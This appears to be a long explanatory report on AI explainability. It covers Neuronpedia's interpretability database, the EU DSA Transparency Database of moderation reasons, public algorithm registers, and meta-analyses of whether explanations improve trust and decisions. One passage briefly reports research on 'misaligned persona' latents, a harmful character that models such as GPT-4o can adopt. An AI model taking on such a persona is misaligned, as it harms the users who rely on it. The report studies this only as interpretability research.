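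OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. About one in 300 reached 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and most of the neurons in that group were not very interesting. Human-written descriptions were better than GPT-4's. The method also worked less well on larger models, which people most need to understand.

A high score was only weak evidence that a description was correct. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions by checking whether each neuron responded to all texts about the described concept and to no others, and whether changing the neuron's activity affected how the model handled that concept. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and changing those neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept.

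### From a game to a research tool

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 small, using OpenAI's data and code. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it grew into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a description, which software then scored.

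Players submitted more than 10,000 descriptions, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. A database that kept the better description each time would therefore be better than one written by GPT-4 alone. However, the scores came from OpenAI's method, which can favor overly broad descriptions, so the higher-scoring description was not always the more accurate one.

Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it helped with only one narrow research question, and he rebuilt the site for researchers who study sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 he released the software and data for anyone to copy and change. Research groups can now run their own public or private versions of Neuronpedia and load their own models.

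Free copying also protects the data if the site closes, as other sites of this kind have. The start-up Goodfire let the public explore Llama 3 8B on its own website but has since retired the site, according to a February 2026 note on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Goodfire's dictionary of latents for a larger Llama model is still on Neuronpedia.

Decode Research runs Neuronpedia and develops SAELens, a software library for training sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic among its supporters. Anthropic therefore helps fund a site that promotes Anthropic's methods. Outsiders can check the data because the models are open, but a method's prominence on the home page is not an independent endorsement.

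### How much it holds

| | March 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Over 4 terabytes | Over 5 terabytes |
| Models | 11 | 40 |
| Latents and similar items | Over 60 million | 50 million searchable |
| Neurons | Not stated | 8.6 million in 10 models |
| Attention heads | Not stated | Over 36,000 in 37 models |

The number of latents only appears to have fallen. One Google collection added more than 64 million in early 2026, so the figure for searchable latents is either out of date or covers only part of the database.

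Neuronpedia started with only the neurons of GPT-2 small. In November 2026 its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons in nine models, although the *Introduction* in its documentation counts ten. The announcement also reported 1.3 million descriptions from the research community. If each covers a different neuron, about 15% of the neurons have one. These descriptions need particular caution because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that methods that write a description in a single pass struggle with such neurons, and proposes sorting a neuron's activations into groups and refining the explanation step by step.

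The attention heads have no such descriptions, but visitors can see which earlier words a head attends to in sample texts. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives the example of a text that repeats the species name *Glenea anticepunctata*. At each part of the repeated name, one head in a small Qwen model attends to the part that came next in the earlier occurrence, which helps the model copy the rest. Lin and Chanin found this head by ranking all 192 heads in the model by how strongly they showed this copying pattern. A researcher can build an explanation from such data, but a visitor without training would get little from it.

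### What each organisation has contributed

| Organisation | Main contributions | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 |
| Anthropic | Circuit tracing, HeadVis, Assistant Axis, natural language autoencoders, Jacobian lens | Other developers' open models |
| OpenAI | Sparse autoencoders, experimental models with simplified circuits | GPT-2 small, CircuitGPT |
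| Alibaba | Qwen Scope | Qwen 3.5 |
| Goodfire | A sparse autoencoder | Llama 3.3 70B |
| EleutherAI | Sparse autoencoders | Llama 3.1 8B |
| OpenMOSS (Fudan University) | Llama Scope, circuit tracing that includes attention | Llama 3.1 8B and a version trained on DeepSeek R1's answers |

Gemma Scope 2 is the largest of these collections whose size Neuronpedia gives. It contains sparse autoencoders and transcoders for ten Gemma 3 models, with a basic version and one trained to follow instructions at each of five sizes. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Google had finished the autoencoders but Neuronpedia was still uploading their pages and descriptions.

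Companies contribute mostly dictionaries of latents, and Neuronpedia obtains the descriptions. For example, Neuronpedia labels one latent from Google's original Gemma Scope "phrases that indicate explanations or elucidations". Neuronpedia's bot requested that label from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

A model can have a dictionary and still be mostly unexplained. Lin and Chanin list 14 new sparse autoencoders for 14 models, and each covers a single layer. The small Qwen model with the copying head has 24 layers, and its autoencoder covers one.

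Anthropic has contributed mainly tools. Its Assistant Axis lets visitors chat with two versions of a Llama model and compare the answers. One version has a limit on its internal activity that is meant to stop it from drifting away from the character of a helpful assistant. HeadVis, which Luger, Kamath and colleagues introduced in May 2026, supplies the pages on attention heads. Anthropic states in the *headvis* code repository that it does not maintain the code or accept contributions, so Neuronpedia can't count on the company to fix faults.

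Individuals contribute too. Caleb DeLeeuw trained a natural language autoencoder for one of the smallest Gemma 4 models on a consumer graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory. The autoencoder is unfinished, but it suggests that people without a laboratory's budget can at least experiment with the method on small models.

### The joint circuits study

The clearest case of laboratories working together is *The Circuits Research Landscape*, which Neuronpedia published in August 2025. It has 18 authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's attribution graphs would work on other models and when other people used them.

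Anthropic had released software for making the graphs in May 2025 and helped the other groups use it. EleutherAI and Goodfire also wrote their own versions. The groups reproduced many of the original findings. The results from independent software are the best evidence, because a fault in Anthropic's code could not have affected them.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Google's small Gemma 2 2B used the intermediate step "Texas", as Claude 3.5 Haiku had. The graph also contained shortcuts from Dallas straight to Austin. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes two tests of the longer route through "Texas". Suppressing the "Texas" latents changed the answer to Albany, the capital of New York, and suppressing the "capital" latents changed it to Texas. Lin considers these results strong evidence for the route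 but not proof.

Goodfire's researchers studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible ending is a number above 11. Some latents suppressed numbers below 11 when the first year ended in a number close to 11. Others promoted large numbers whatever the first year was. One promoted even numbers after an odd year, which doesn't help with the task. The graph suggested that GPT-2 relies on a collection of rough heuristics, which differs somewhat from what earlier researchers had concluded using another method.

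Four teams also shared the work of comparing eleven transcoder designs. A single group might have struggled because storing the activations of one small Llama model for a billion tokens takes over 130 terabytes. The teams scored each design by how much of the influence on an answer its graphs traced to the prompt rather than to unexplained errors. Transcoders whose latents can affect all later layers generally scored best, but simpler ones that handle one layer at a time scored nearly as well.

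The teams also published their failures. Extra training on GPT-2 brought the rebuilt model's predictions closer to the original's but slightly lowered its explanation score, from 0.723 to 0.705. This gives other researchers a reason not to judge transcoders only by how closely the predictions match.

The study also found serious limits in the graphs. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. Other researchers had found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a spiral and add them by a kind of trigonometry. The graphs didn't show this structure, only something like a table of answers for particular combinations of numbers. In many cases the errors were so large that the researchers couldn't trace the important steps.

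These candid results come from people with an interest in the method's success. They concern small models, because the groups shared software and labour but not their companies' best models.

### No closed commercial models

The 40 models on Neuronpedia's list are all open. Google made 18 of them, Alibaba 12, Meta and OpenAI three each, the Allen Institute for AI two, and DeepSeek and EleutherAI one each. The list has no version of Gemini, no closed GPT model, and no version of Claude, although Anthropic contributes more tools than any other company in the table.

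Companies have made such explanations for their own use and for research papers. The joint study mentions sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but the OpenAI autoencoders on Neuronpedia are for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Anthropic has published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku on prompts that the company selected. Outsiders can read these graphs but can't trace a different prompt or change a latent to test a proposed step.

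The gap has a practical cause as well as a commercial one. A dictionary of latents is of little use without access to the model's activations, so to make one useful, a company would have to release the model or offer a service that runs it. But nothing technical prevents a company from depositing descriptions of latents with the passages that activate them. Until one does, the database will not cover the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and findings from smaller open models may not apply to them.

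### How reliable are the descriptions?

Latent 496 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has two machine-written descriptions on Neuronpedia, "internet links or technical terms" and "references to technical specifications and product details". Neither has a score, and nobody has commented on the entry. The same page lists the ten tokens that the latent makes most likely to come next, including "V", "vent" and "vest". All ten begin with the letter v, but neither description includes this obvious pattern.

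Neuronpedia's entry for a latent in EleutherAI's small Pythia model also has a machine-written description without a score. Two entries are too few to show how common this is, and Neuronpedia's published totals don't separate scored descriptions from unscored ones. Cost is one likely reason descriptions go unscored. At the $0.24 that Lin once paid per score, scoring 50 million descriptions would cost $12 million. Cheaper tests now exist, but they still cost money.

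Human-written descriptions are rare. In March 2025 the database had more than 50 million descriptions, and the game had produced about one for every 5,000. People can still add descriptions, but even if they added a hundred times as many as the game produced, those would make up only about 2% of the total.

More scores would not settle whether the latents are interpretable, because researchers disagree about how to measure that. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) points out that the usual tests do not separate the quality of a latent from the quality of its description. A low score could mean that the latent has no clear meaning, that the description missed its meaning, or that the judge model made mistakes.

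The descriptions can improve as better models become available. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* reports that in November 2025 the site updated many of its Gemma Scope labels with a method designed for newer reasoning models. A researcher who cites a label should therefore record which model wrote it and when.

The safest use of a description is as a search term. On many entries, a visitor can read the passages that activate the latent and type in a new sentence to see whether it does too, so a wrong description is easy to catch once someone has opened the entry. But a researcher searching for latents about a subject may miss the relevant one entirely if its description is wrong.

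### Who uses the database?

By August 2025, people had made more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. This count indicates interest in the tool but doesn't measure how many graphs led to a discovery. The joint study is the most substantial research closely tied to the site.

Neuronpedia also highlights a preprint by Giuseppe Birardi, who automated the grouping of related latents in a graph. On questions about US state capitals, his groups were easier to interpret than those from a method that groups latents by their geometry. Andy Arditi and a colleague looked in open Qwen and Llama models for latents linked to a "misaligned persona", a harmful character that a model can adopt. OpenAI had reported such latents in GPT-4o, which outsiders can't inspect. Arditi's sparse autoencoders are now in the database, so other researchers can examine the evidence.

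Some of the material counts against the database's own approach. Neuronpedia hosts data from AxBench, the benchmark on which simple prompting beat sparse autoencoders.

Almost all the uses that Neuronpedia describes are in research, and its stated purpose is to speed up researchers' work by providing displays, tools and hosting. Lin's team has built a prototype for testing the safety of particular models, but the site's accounts of its work include no case of a regulator, court or lender relying on an entry. The players of the original game may have been the closest Neuronpedia has come to a general audience.

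The refused loan applicant would find little in these databases to help her. Suppose her lender had built its system on an open Qwen model, and a database had a well-described latent for missed payments. She could learn from the entry that the model can represent missed payments, but not whether that latent affected her refusal. To find out, someone would have to run her file through the lender's own version of the model, which might differ from the open one after further training.

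## What do public registers of automated decisions contain?

The EU's DSA Transparency Database is the largest public collection of companies' reasons for their decisions. It holds billions of short records, each about one content moderation decision, such as a platform's removal of a post or a product listing. The records contain almost nothing about the models that helped make those decisions. Neuronpedia describes the insides of models but doesn't cover decisions about people. Some governments also keep registers of the AI systems that public bodies use, but these don't include individual decisions.

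The reason given for a decision can be very different from an explanation of the model behind it, even if both are true. Suppose software removes a post containing a threat, and the platform gives "violent threats" as its reason. That reason is correct, because it names the rule the post broke. But the software may have removed the post because it mentioned a football club whose fans had posted many earlier threats. Only an explanation of the model would show that the software might also remove harmless posts about the club.

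### The duty to file a reason

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, requires companies that store content for their users to send a statement of reasons to anyone whose content or account they restrict. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement as a tool that helps users understand and potentially challenge decisions.

Online platforms must also send a copy to the Commission's public database, leaving out personal data. The database opened on 25 September 2023, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. At first only very large platforms, with at least 45 million users in the EU, had to file. Other platforms followed in February 2024.

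The copies do not include the post, picture or product itself, so an outsider who reads the reason cannot judge whether it fits the content.

### What the form asks

Platforms fill in a form with 35 fields, many of which require a choice from a fixed list. The table lists the main fields, taken from *API and Schema*, the European Commission's technical guide to the form.

| Part of the form | How the platform answers | Compulsory? |
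|---|---|---|
| Restriction, such as removal or suspension | Chooses from lists | Yes |
| Facts relied on | Writes up to 5,000 characters | Yes |
| Ground for the decision | Chooses "illegal" or "incompatible with terms" | Yes |
| Why the content falls under that ground | Writes up to 2,000 characters | Yes |
| Category, such as scams or self-harm | Chooses one | Yes |
| More specific keywords | Chooses from a list | No |
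| Link to the rule | Gives a web address | No |
| Language of the content | Chooses from a list | No |
| Automated detection | Yes or no | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully, partially or not | Yes |

The last two rows list the form's only questions about automation. A platform doesn't have to name its software or report the software's inputs or confidence level. "Partially automated" could describe a moderator who studied a post carefully after software flagged it, or one who accepted the software's suggestion within seconds.

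If a lender had to use this form for the refusal in the loan example, it could truthfully write "does not meet our lending criteria" and mark the decision as fully automated, which would give the applicant nothing to check. It could also write "recorded arrears and no guarantor" in the same box, and she could check both facts against her own papers. The form allows either answer, so its value depends largely on what platforms write in the two text boxes.

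### A statement with a usable reason

Few people outside the companies have read many of these texts closely. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 real statements, each from a different platform. The most informative is about a browser extension, a small program that adds functions to a web browser.

Like all 25, this statement identifies the platform, the restriction, where and from when it applies, and how far the decision was automated. It also gives a specific reason for removing the extension, which is that it requested two permissions, named in the statement, and did not use them. Permissions control what an extension may do, such as whether it can read the pages a user visits.

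The developer can check this reason by searching her code for the two permissions. If the extension uses them, she has evidence that the platform made a mistake and can use it to contest the decision. If it doesn't, she has recourse, because she knows what to remove before she resubmits the extension.

The statement still doesn't explain a model. If software made the finding, the statement doesn't show how the software searched the code or how often it misses a permission that an extension uses. The developer can contest the removal without this information, but a regulator would need it to investigate whether the software regularly makes such mistakes.

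### How much the database holds

According to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* home page, 367 active platforms filed about 3.8 billion statements in the 180 days to early September 2026, or about 21 million a day. The platforms described 43% of the decisions in these statements as fully automated.

The total number of statements changes quickly because it covers only the latest six months. The European Commission's *Search "Statements of reasons"* page showed 3.1 billion on 21 July 2026. By 20 August the Commission counted 4.5 billion, and less than two weeks later the total had dropped by about 650 million. Far more statements must have left the six-month window than entered it, so a few very large batches can move the total.

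Many of the statements concern product listings rather than speech. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a website that regroups the Commission's data, attributes most statements to a few marketplaces and puts Google Shopping's removals of product listings at hundreds of millions a month. The site is unofficial, but its account is consistent with the Commission's own ranking, in which two of the three most common categories concern unsafe products and consumer information. The 43% figure may therefore reflect how shops check listings more than how social networks judge posts.

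Visitors who search the database first see a list with the platform, type of restriction, category and date of each statement. On one page of 50 entries from 20 July 2026, 34 had the category "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". One page isn't a random sample, but that category is also the most common in the whole database.

### What the records revealed about moderation

The database has a separate record for every decision, so researchers can do their own counts when they compare platforms. Before it opened, they relied mainly on totals that each company compiled in its own way.

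Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements that eight very large platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024 to see whether platforms moderate differently in different countries. Platforms applied 99% of the decisions in the same way across the EU and the other countries in the European Economic Area, and only TikTok, YouTube and X reported any restrictions limited to particular countries. National laws on speech differ within Europe, so this is evidence that platforms mostly enforce one set of rules across the region.

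They also found that automated decisions were faster than human ones and more likely to apply everywhere rather than only in certain countries. Platforms probably automate the easy cases and leave those that depend on national law to people, so this doesn't show that automation causes the difference. Papaevangelou and Votta also point out that platforms don't have to report the language of the content. Researchers therefore can't use the database to find out whether automated moderation works worse in languages with less training data, such as Maltese.

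*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reports a 2024 estimate by Kaushal and colleagues that more than 99.8% of statements cited a breach of the platform's own terms rather than a law. Companies' private rules, not national laws, are therefore the stated basis for almost all moderation in the EU. Some of the content may still have been illegal, because platforms usually ban illegal content in their terms too. A company can remove a threat under those terms without deciding whether it was a crime.

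Platforms also differ in how much they report. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that TikTok reported nearly 350 times as many actions per user as X. Some of that gap may come from stricter moderation and some from fuller reporting, but the database alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Do the records match the companies' own reports?

Large platforms must also publish transparency reports, which give totals for the same kinds of decision, so anyone can compare a company's reports with the statements it submitted to the database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) did this for the eight largest social media platforms in *The DSA Transparency Database*. They used all 353.12 million statements from the database's first 100 days and found many inconsistencies, with more at X than at any other platform.

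The contradictions between the companies' reports and the database were especially clear for automation. X's reports described some automated moderation, but the company filed no automated decisions in the database. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram also reported extensive fully automated moderation but recorded none in the database. The companies may have used different definitions in the two places. A researcher who relied only on the database would have concluded that people were involved in every decision at Facebook and Instagram.

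This also weakens the findings about automation and speed. Papaevangelou and Votta studied the same eight platforms over much of the same period, so their data included the doubtful entries.

Some faults came from the form, which had no field to indicate that a restriction applied to an account instead of a particular post, so platforms chose "other" and described the account in the text. Others came from how companies understood the law. Snapchat recorded notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must prioritise, before the EU had officially established that role. The company seems to have confused the role with its own programme of the same name.

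This kind of comparison can show that two accounts conflict, but not which is true, because the company wrote both. Tessa and colleagues therefore propose a second check, in which regulators or approved researchers obtain the original content and work out what the company should have written in its statements. The DSA allows this access, but researchers have found it slow and hard to get.

### New rules and old gaps

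On 1 July 2025 the Commission introduced a standard format for the transparency reports and changed the database's categories to match. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) tested these changes using 630.27 million statements from the second half of 2025. The same eight platforms all had problems with the format, timing, consistency or completeness of what they filed.

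The law requires platforms to file "without undue delay". YouTube generally took one day, and LinkedIn and Snapchat filed almost immediately. The median of TikTok's daily average delays was about 17 days, and X's was about 31. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, TikTok filed nothing on 36 days, and Pinterest had a 16-day gap in October.

Platforms filed many of the missing statements later, so the gaps are less of a problem for calculating yearly totals than for following a crisis as it happens. A sudden drop in a platform's statements could reflect a real change in moderation or a fault in its filing software.

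The standard reports also contain errors. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people. Trujillo and colleagues could account for fewer than 29 million, even after adding every Dutch business and an average month's foreign tourists. A common format makes such figures easier to find and compare, but someone still has to check them.

### Could the records detect a change during an election?

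Researchers could use the European Parliament election of June 2024 to test what the database can detect. In their risk reports, platforms described extra measures for the election. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube listed the most, and TikTok had created new automatic safeguards. If these measures led to more removals or different ones, the statements in the database should have changed.

*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether platforms' reported moderation changed around the 2024 European Parliament election, using 1.58 billion statements that eight platforms filed between March and October of that year. It compared the 97 days before the vote with the 38 days from the vote until the Parliament elected the Commission's president, and with the 105 days after that. It found no meaningful difference.

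The result has at least two explanations. Platforms may have done less than they promised, or the database may be too coarse to show what they did. Some election measures, such as links to official voting information, don't restrict anyone's content and would produce no statements. Others could be recorded under a general category. If a platform removed thousands of false claims about polling stations and filed them as "other violation", a researcher could not separate them from ordinary spam.

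### How generic are the reasons?

Platforms may choose general categories because these require less work and reveal less. Ranucci and colleagues suggest that the form also encourages this choice. Its catch-all category for other breaches of a platform's terms includes keywords such as nudity and goods that the platform does not allow, which overlap with specific categories such as the one for prohibited products. Every breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so a platform that removes a listing for a banned knife can correctly choose either category.

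The 14 specific categories describe harms, but many platform rules cover other matters. For example, no category fits a seller who failed to verify her identity or a user who wasn't eligible for an account. Ranucci and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to match the written rules of 31 large services to the categories, and found that Wikipedia's rules matched only two of the specific ones.

That part of the study is weak evidence. In a sample of 75 passages, only about 30% of the categories GPT-4.1 assigned matched those chosen by a single author without legal training. The overlap in the form itself is much stronger evidence, because anyone can check it by reading the lists. The study also covers written rules, not actual statements, so it cannot show how often vague reasons result from the form's design rather than a company's reluctance.

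Brandes's 25 statements offer a direct, though much smaller, look at what platforms write. He put the database's list of platforms in random order and took one statement from each until he had 25, mostly from 2 November 2026. A language model graded the texts and Brandes checked its grades. In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the content broke the rule:

- Fifteen repeated the ground or category, described the review process, or named no rule at all.
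- Three named a more specific rule but not what in the content had broken it.

The other seven named some feature of the content, such as the browser extension's unused permissions. Only the extension's statement met a stricter standard, which required a factual statement about the particular item. A marketplace's remark that an item "contains pre-owned products" met only the first standard.

With so few statements, the share of platforms that give no real reason could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 85%. The sample also gives a small news site the same weight as a platform that files millions of statements a day, so it doesn't measure the share of all statements that give no real reason. The finding is more credible because Brandes wrote down beforehand that he expected most platforms to explain how their rule applied.

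Several statements had placeholders in compulsory fields. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the field for the facts. Another admitted that it did not know when the content had appeared and had entered the date of the decision so that it could upload the statement. Both entries would pass an automatic check for missing answers. Ranucci and colleagues propose making more fields compulsory, but a platform can fill in a compulsory field without giving any information.

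None of the 25 public statements included instructions for appealing, partly because the public form has no field for them. The statement sent to the user must include them. One public statement did contain advice on recourse, which was that a host could return to offering short stays by updating registration details.

The German civil-rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argues that the law already requires more detail. According to its complaint, *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), a statement of reasons must identify the restricted content and give enough facts for the user to understand the basis of the decision. If regulators enforced that reading, users would receive better reasons but still no explanation of the software, because a platform can fully describe a post and the rule it broke without disclosing how its classifier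 found the post.

### Registers of government systems

Another kind of register has one entry for each system. The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, with about a hundred entries. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government bodies which AI systems they used or were testing. They reported 433, and only about 5% were in the register. Registration was not legally required, so leaving a system out did not necessarily break a rule.

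The United Kingdom has a standard form for such entries, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. It covers who is responsible for a tool, its purpose, what data it uses and how staff use its output. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024. In January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records. Neither the Dutch nor the British figures show how many people read the entries or whether anyone has used one to find a fault.

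Register entries can contain more about a model than any statement of reasons. Amsterdam's city register, which is older than the national one, described a random forest that scored reports of suspected illegal holiday lets to help staff decide which to investigate first. According to the entry, staff could use SHAP values to see which facts had raised or lowered a score. A resident could learn from the entry what kind of model the city used, but not which facts had raised the score for her own address.

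### The EU register of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, which include models that assess people's creditworthiness. A July 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk duties for such uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so the public can't expect a complete register before then.

Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, the developer must register a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into use. Public authorities that use such a system must also register, but private companies that only use one need not. A bank that bought its loan model from a software company would therefore not appear as a user. Developers of systems for policing, migration and border control register in a section the public cannot see, and developers of systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply,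 register with national authorities.

Developers must state what the system is for and briefly describe its inputs and how it works. For a loan model, "assesses applicants using income, arrears and guarantor records" might be enough. That description doesn't show how the model uses those records, so a lender whose model preferred people with missed payments could file the same sentence.

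## Do explanations improve trust and decisions?

Public registers contain few explanations of models, but a lender can still show explanations to its own staff. A loan officer who sees reasons alongside the model's advice might trust the model more, follow it more often or make better decisions. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, reliance by how often people follow the advice, and accuracy by the share of correct decisions. Any one of these can rise without the others changing.

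### How trust can rise while decisions get no better

Suppose again that the model gives the officer correct advice on 90 of 100 files. She can only approve or refuse, so she decides correctly whenever she follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice. The table shows invented results for four situations.

| Situation | Trust (1 to 7) | Right advice followed (of 90) | Wrong advice followed (of 10) | Correct decisions |
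|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 80 | 4 | 86 |
| Persuasive explanation | 6 | 84 | 8 | 86 |
| Useful explanation | 4 | 84 | 2 | 92 |
| Follows every recommendation | 7 | 90 | 10 | 90 |

The persuasive explanation makes the officer trust the model more and follow it 92 times instead of 84. Her accuracy stays the same because she accepts four more good recommendations and four more bad ones. Researchers who measured only trust would call this explanation a success and see no benefit in the useful explanation, which improves her decisions without changing her trust.

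Accuracy can also mislead, because when a model is more accurate than the person using it, anything that makes her follow it more often tends to raise her accuracy. The officer, for example, would make 90 correct decisions instead of 86 by following every recommendation. Researchers therefore need to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

### The link between explanation and trust

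*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Squaring 0.196 gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the differences in trust.

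The results also varied between studies, and an estimated 78% of that variation (the I² statistic) reflects real differences rather than chance. The correlation is therefore probably stronger than 0.196 in some settings and weaker in others. Atf and Lewis call it both "moderate" and "weak", but on the scale they use, any correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 is weak.

People who already trust a system may rate its explanations more generously, so a correlation doesn't establish that explanations cause trust. The pooled figure also doesn't separate reliable systems from unreliable ones, so it doesn't establish that the trust is justified. Researchers could test whether it is by making a model worse and checking whether people's trust falls, as Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues proposed.

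Trust can also have little to do with what an explanation contains. Atf and Lewis describe a digital tool that Vienna residents helped design, which showed each person's carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of how the tool calculated its results, but the explanation had little effect on their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers, rather than a company, had built it. Eiband and colleagues found that even explanations with no useful content could increase trust.

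### What explanations add to the AI's advice

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of decisions that were either right or wrong. Because the tasks differed, Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference:

$$\text{SMD}=\frac{\text{average with explanations}-\text{average in the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

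The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. If it is ten percentage points, an SMD of 0.5 means the explanation group scored five points higher.

| AI advice with explanations, compared with | Participants | SMD (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help at all | about 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| The AI's prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

With a standard deviation of ten points, the gain would be about five points over unaided people and about one point over people who saw only the prediction. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, so a company that quoted the five-point gain as the benefit of its explanations would also be counting the effect of the prediction.

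Even the one-point gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The SMD compared with the prediction alone was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, which is consistent with no benefit.

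The results for this small effect are more consistent than the I² of 50% suggests. When Haag removed five outliers, I² fell to 15% and the average barely changed, to 0.10. In the comparison with unaided people, removing three outliers lowered the average to 0.40 but left I² at 84%, so the benefit of AI advice as a whole depends heavily on the task and the system.

Haag also compared types of explanation. Compared with showing the prediction alone, feature attributions had an SMD of 0.11, similar examples 0.07, and counterfactuals −0.02. Only the effect of attributions was statistically significant, but the three types didn't differ significantly from one another, so these results are no reason to prefer attributions.

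Haag's analysis leaves out experiments in which people had to predict the model's output, so it doesn't cover whether explanations help people understand a model. It also pools overall accuracy, so it could miss an improvement when the model's advice is wrong if accuracy falls by a similar amount when the advice is right.

Earlier meta-analyses reached similar conclusions. In 2022 Schemmer and colleagues pooled nine articles and found that adding explanations to predictions produced a small gain that was not statistically significant. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Guo and colleagues cite the same analysis as finding that explanations did not significantly improve decisions. Haag's larger collection gives a more precise but not much more encouraging estimate.

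### Following more advice, good and bad

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Each participant judged 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers selected the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

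Half the participants received written explanations and half did not. Half of each group also saw two separate assessments in addition to the overall advice, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. This produced four groups of 60 people.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
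| Overall advice, explained | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments, explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points among people who saw only the overall advice, and by 3.8 points among those who also saw the separate assessments. Mishra and colleagues call this outcome appropriate reliance.

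The name makes the gain sound better than it is, because explanations did not make participants better at spotting the AI's mistakes. People who saw only the overall advice followed right advice about 12 points more often than wrong advice, and the gap was still about 12 points with explanations. Explanations made participants more willing to follow the AI, which raised their accuracy because the AI was usually right.

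All four groups did worse than the 75% they would have scored by following every recommendation. If the participants had been better judges of cars than the AI, the same increase in reliance could have lowered their accuracy. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but the evidence for this gain is modest because the interval ran from no increase to 33%.

More worryingly, showing people both assessments made them more likely to follow the advice, right or wrong, when the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. The share who followed right advice rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the share who rejected wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement was no reason to trust the advice more, because the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

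Participants may have treated agreement as independent confirmation, even though the same language model had produced both assessments. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Mishra and colleagues suggest that people may not have known how to interpret the disagreement, since each explanation supported only its own assessment and none addressed why the two differed.

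### Does persuasive wording make it worse?

Language models can write an explanation in any tone, so a developer could make it as persuasive as possible. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of varying persuasiveness on 320 people. Half predicted whether an adult earned more than a certain amount, and half predicted whether a student would pass a class. Participants saw a prediction from GPT-4o either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After each decision, they learned whether they were right.

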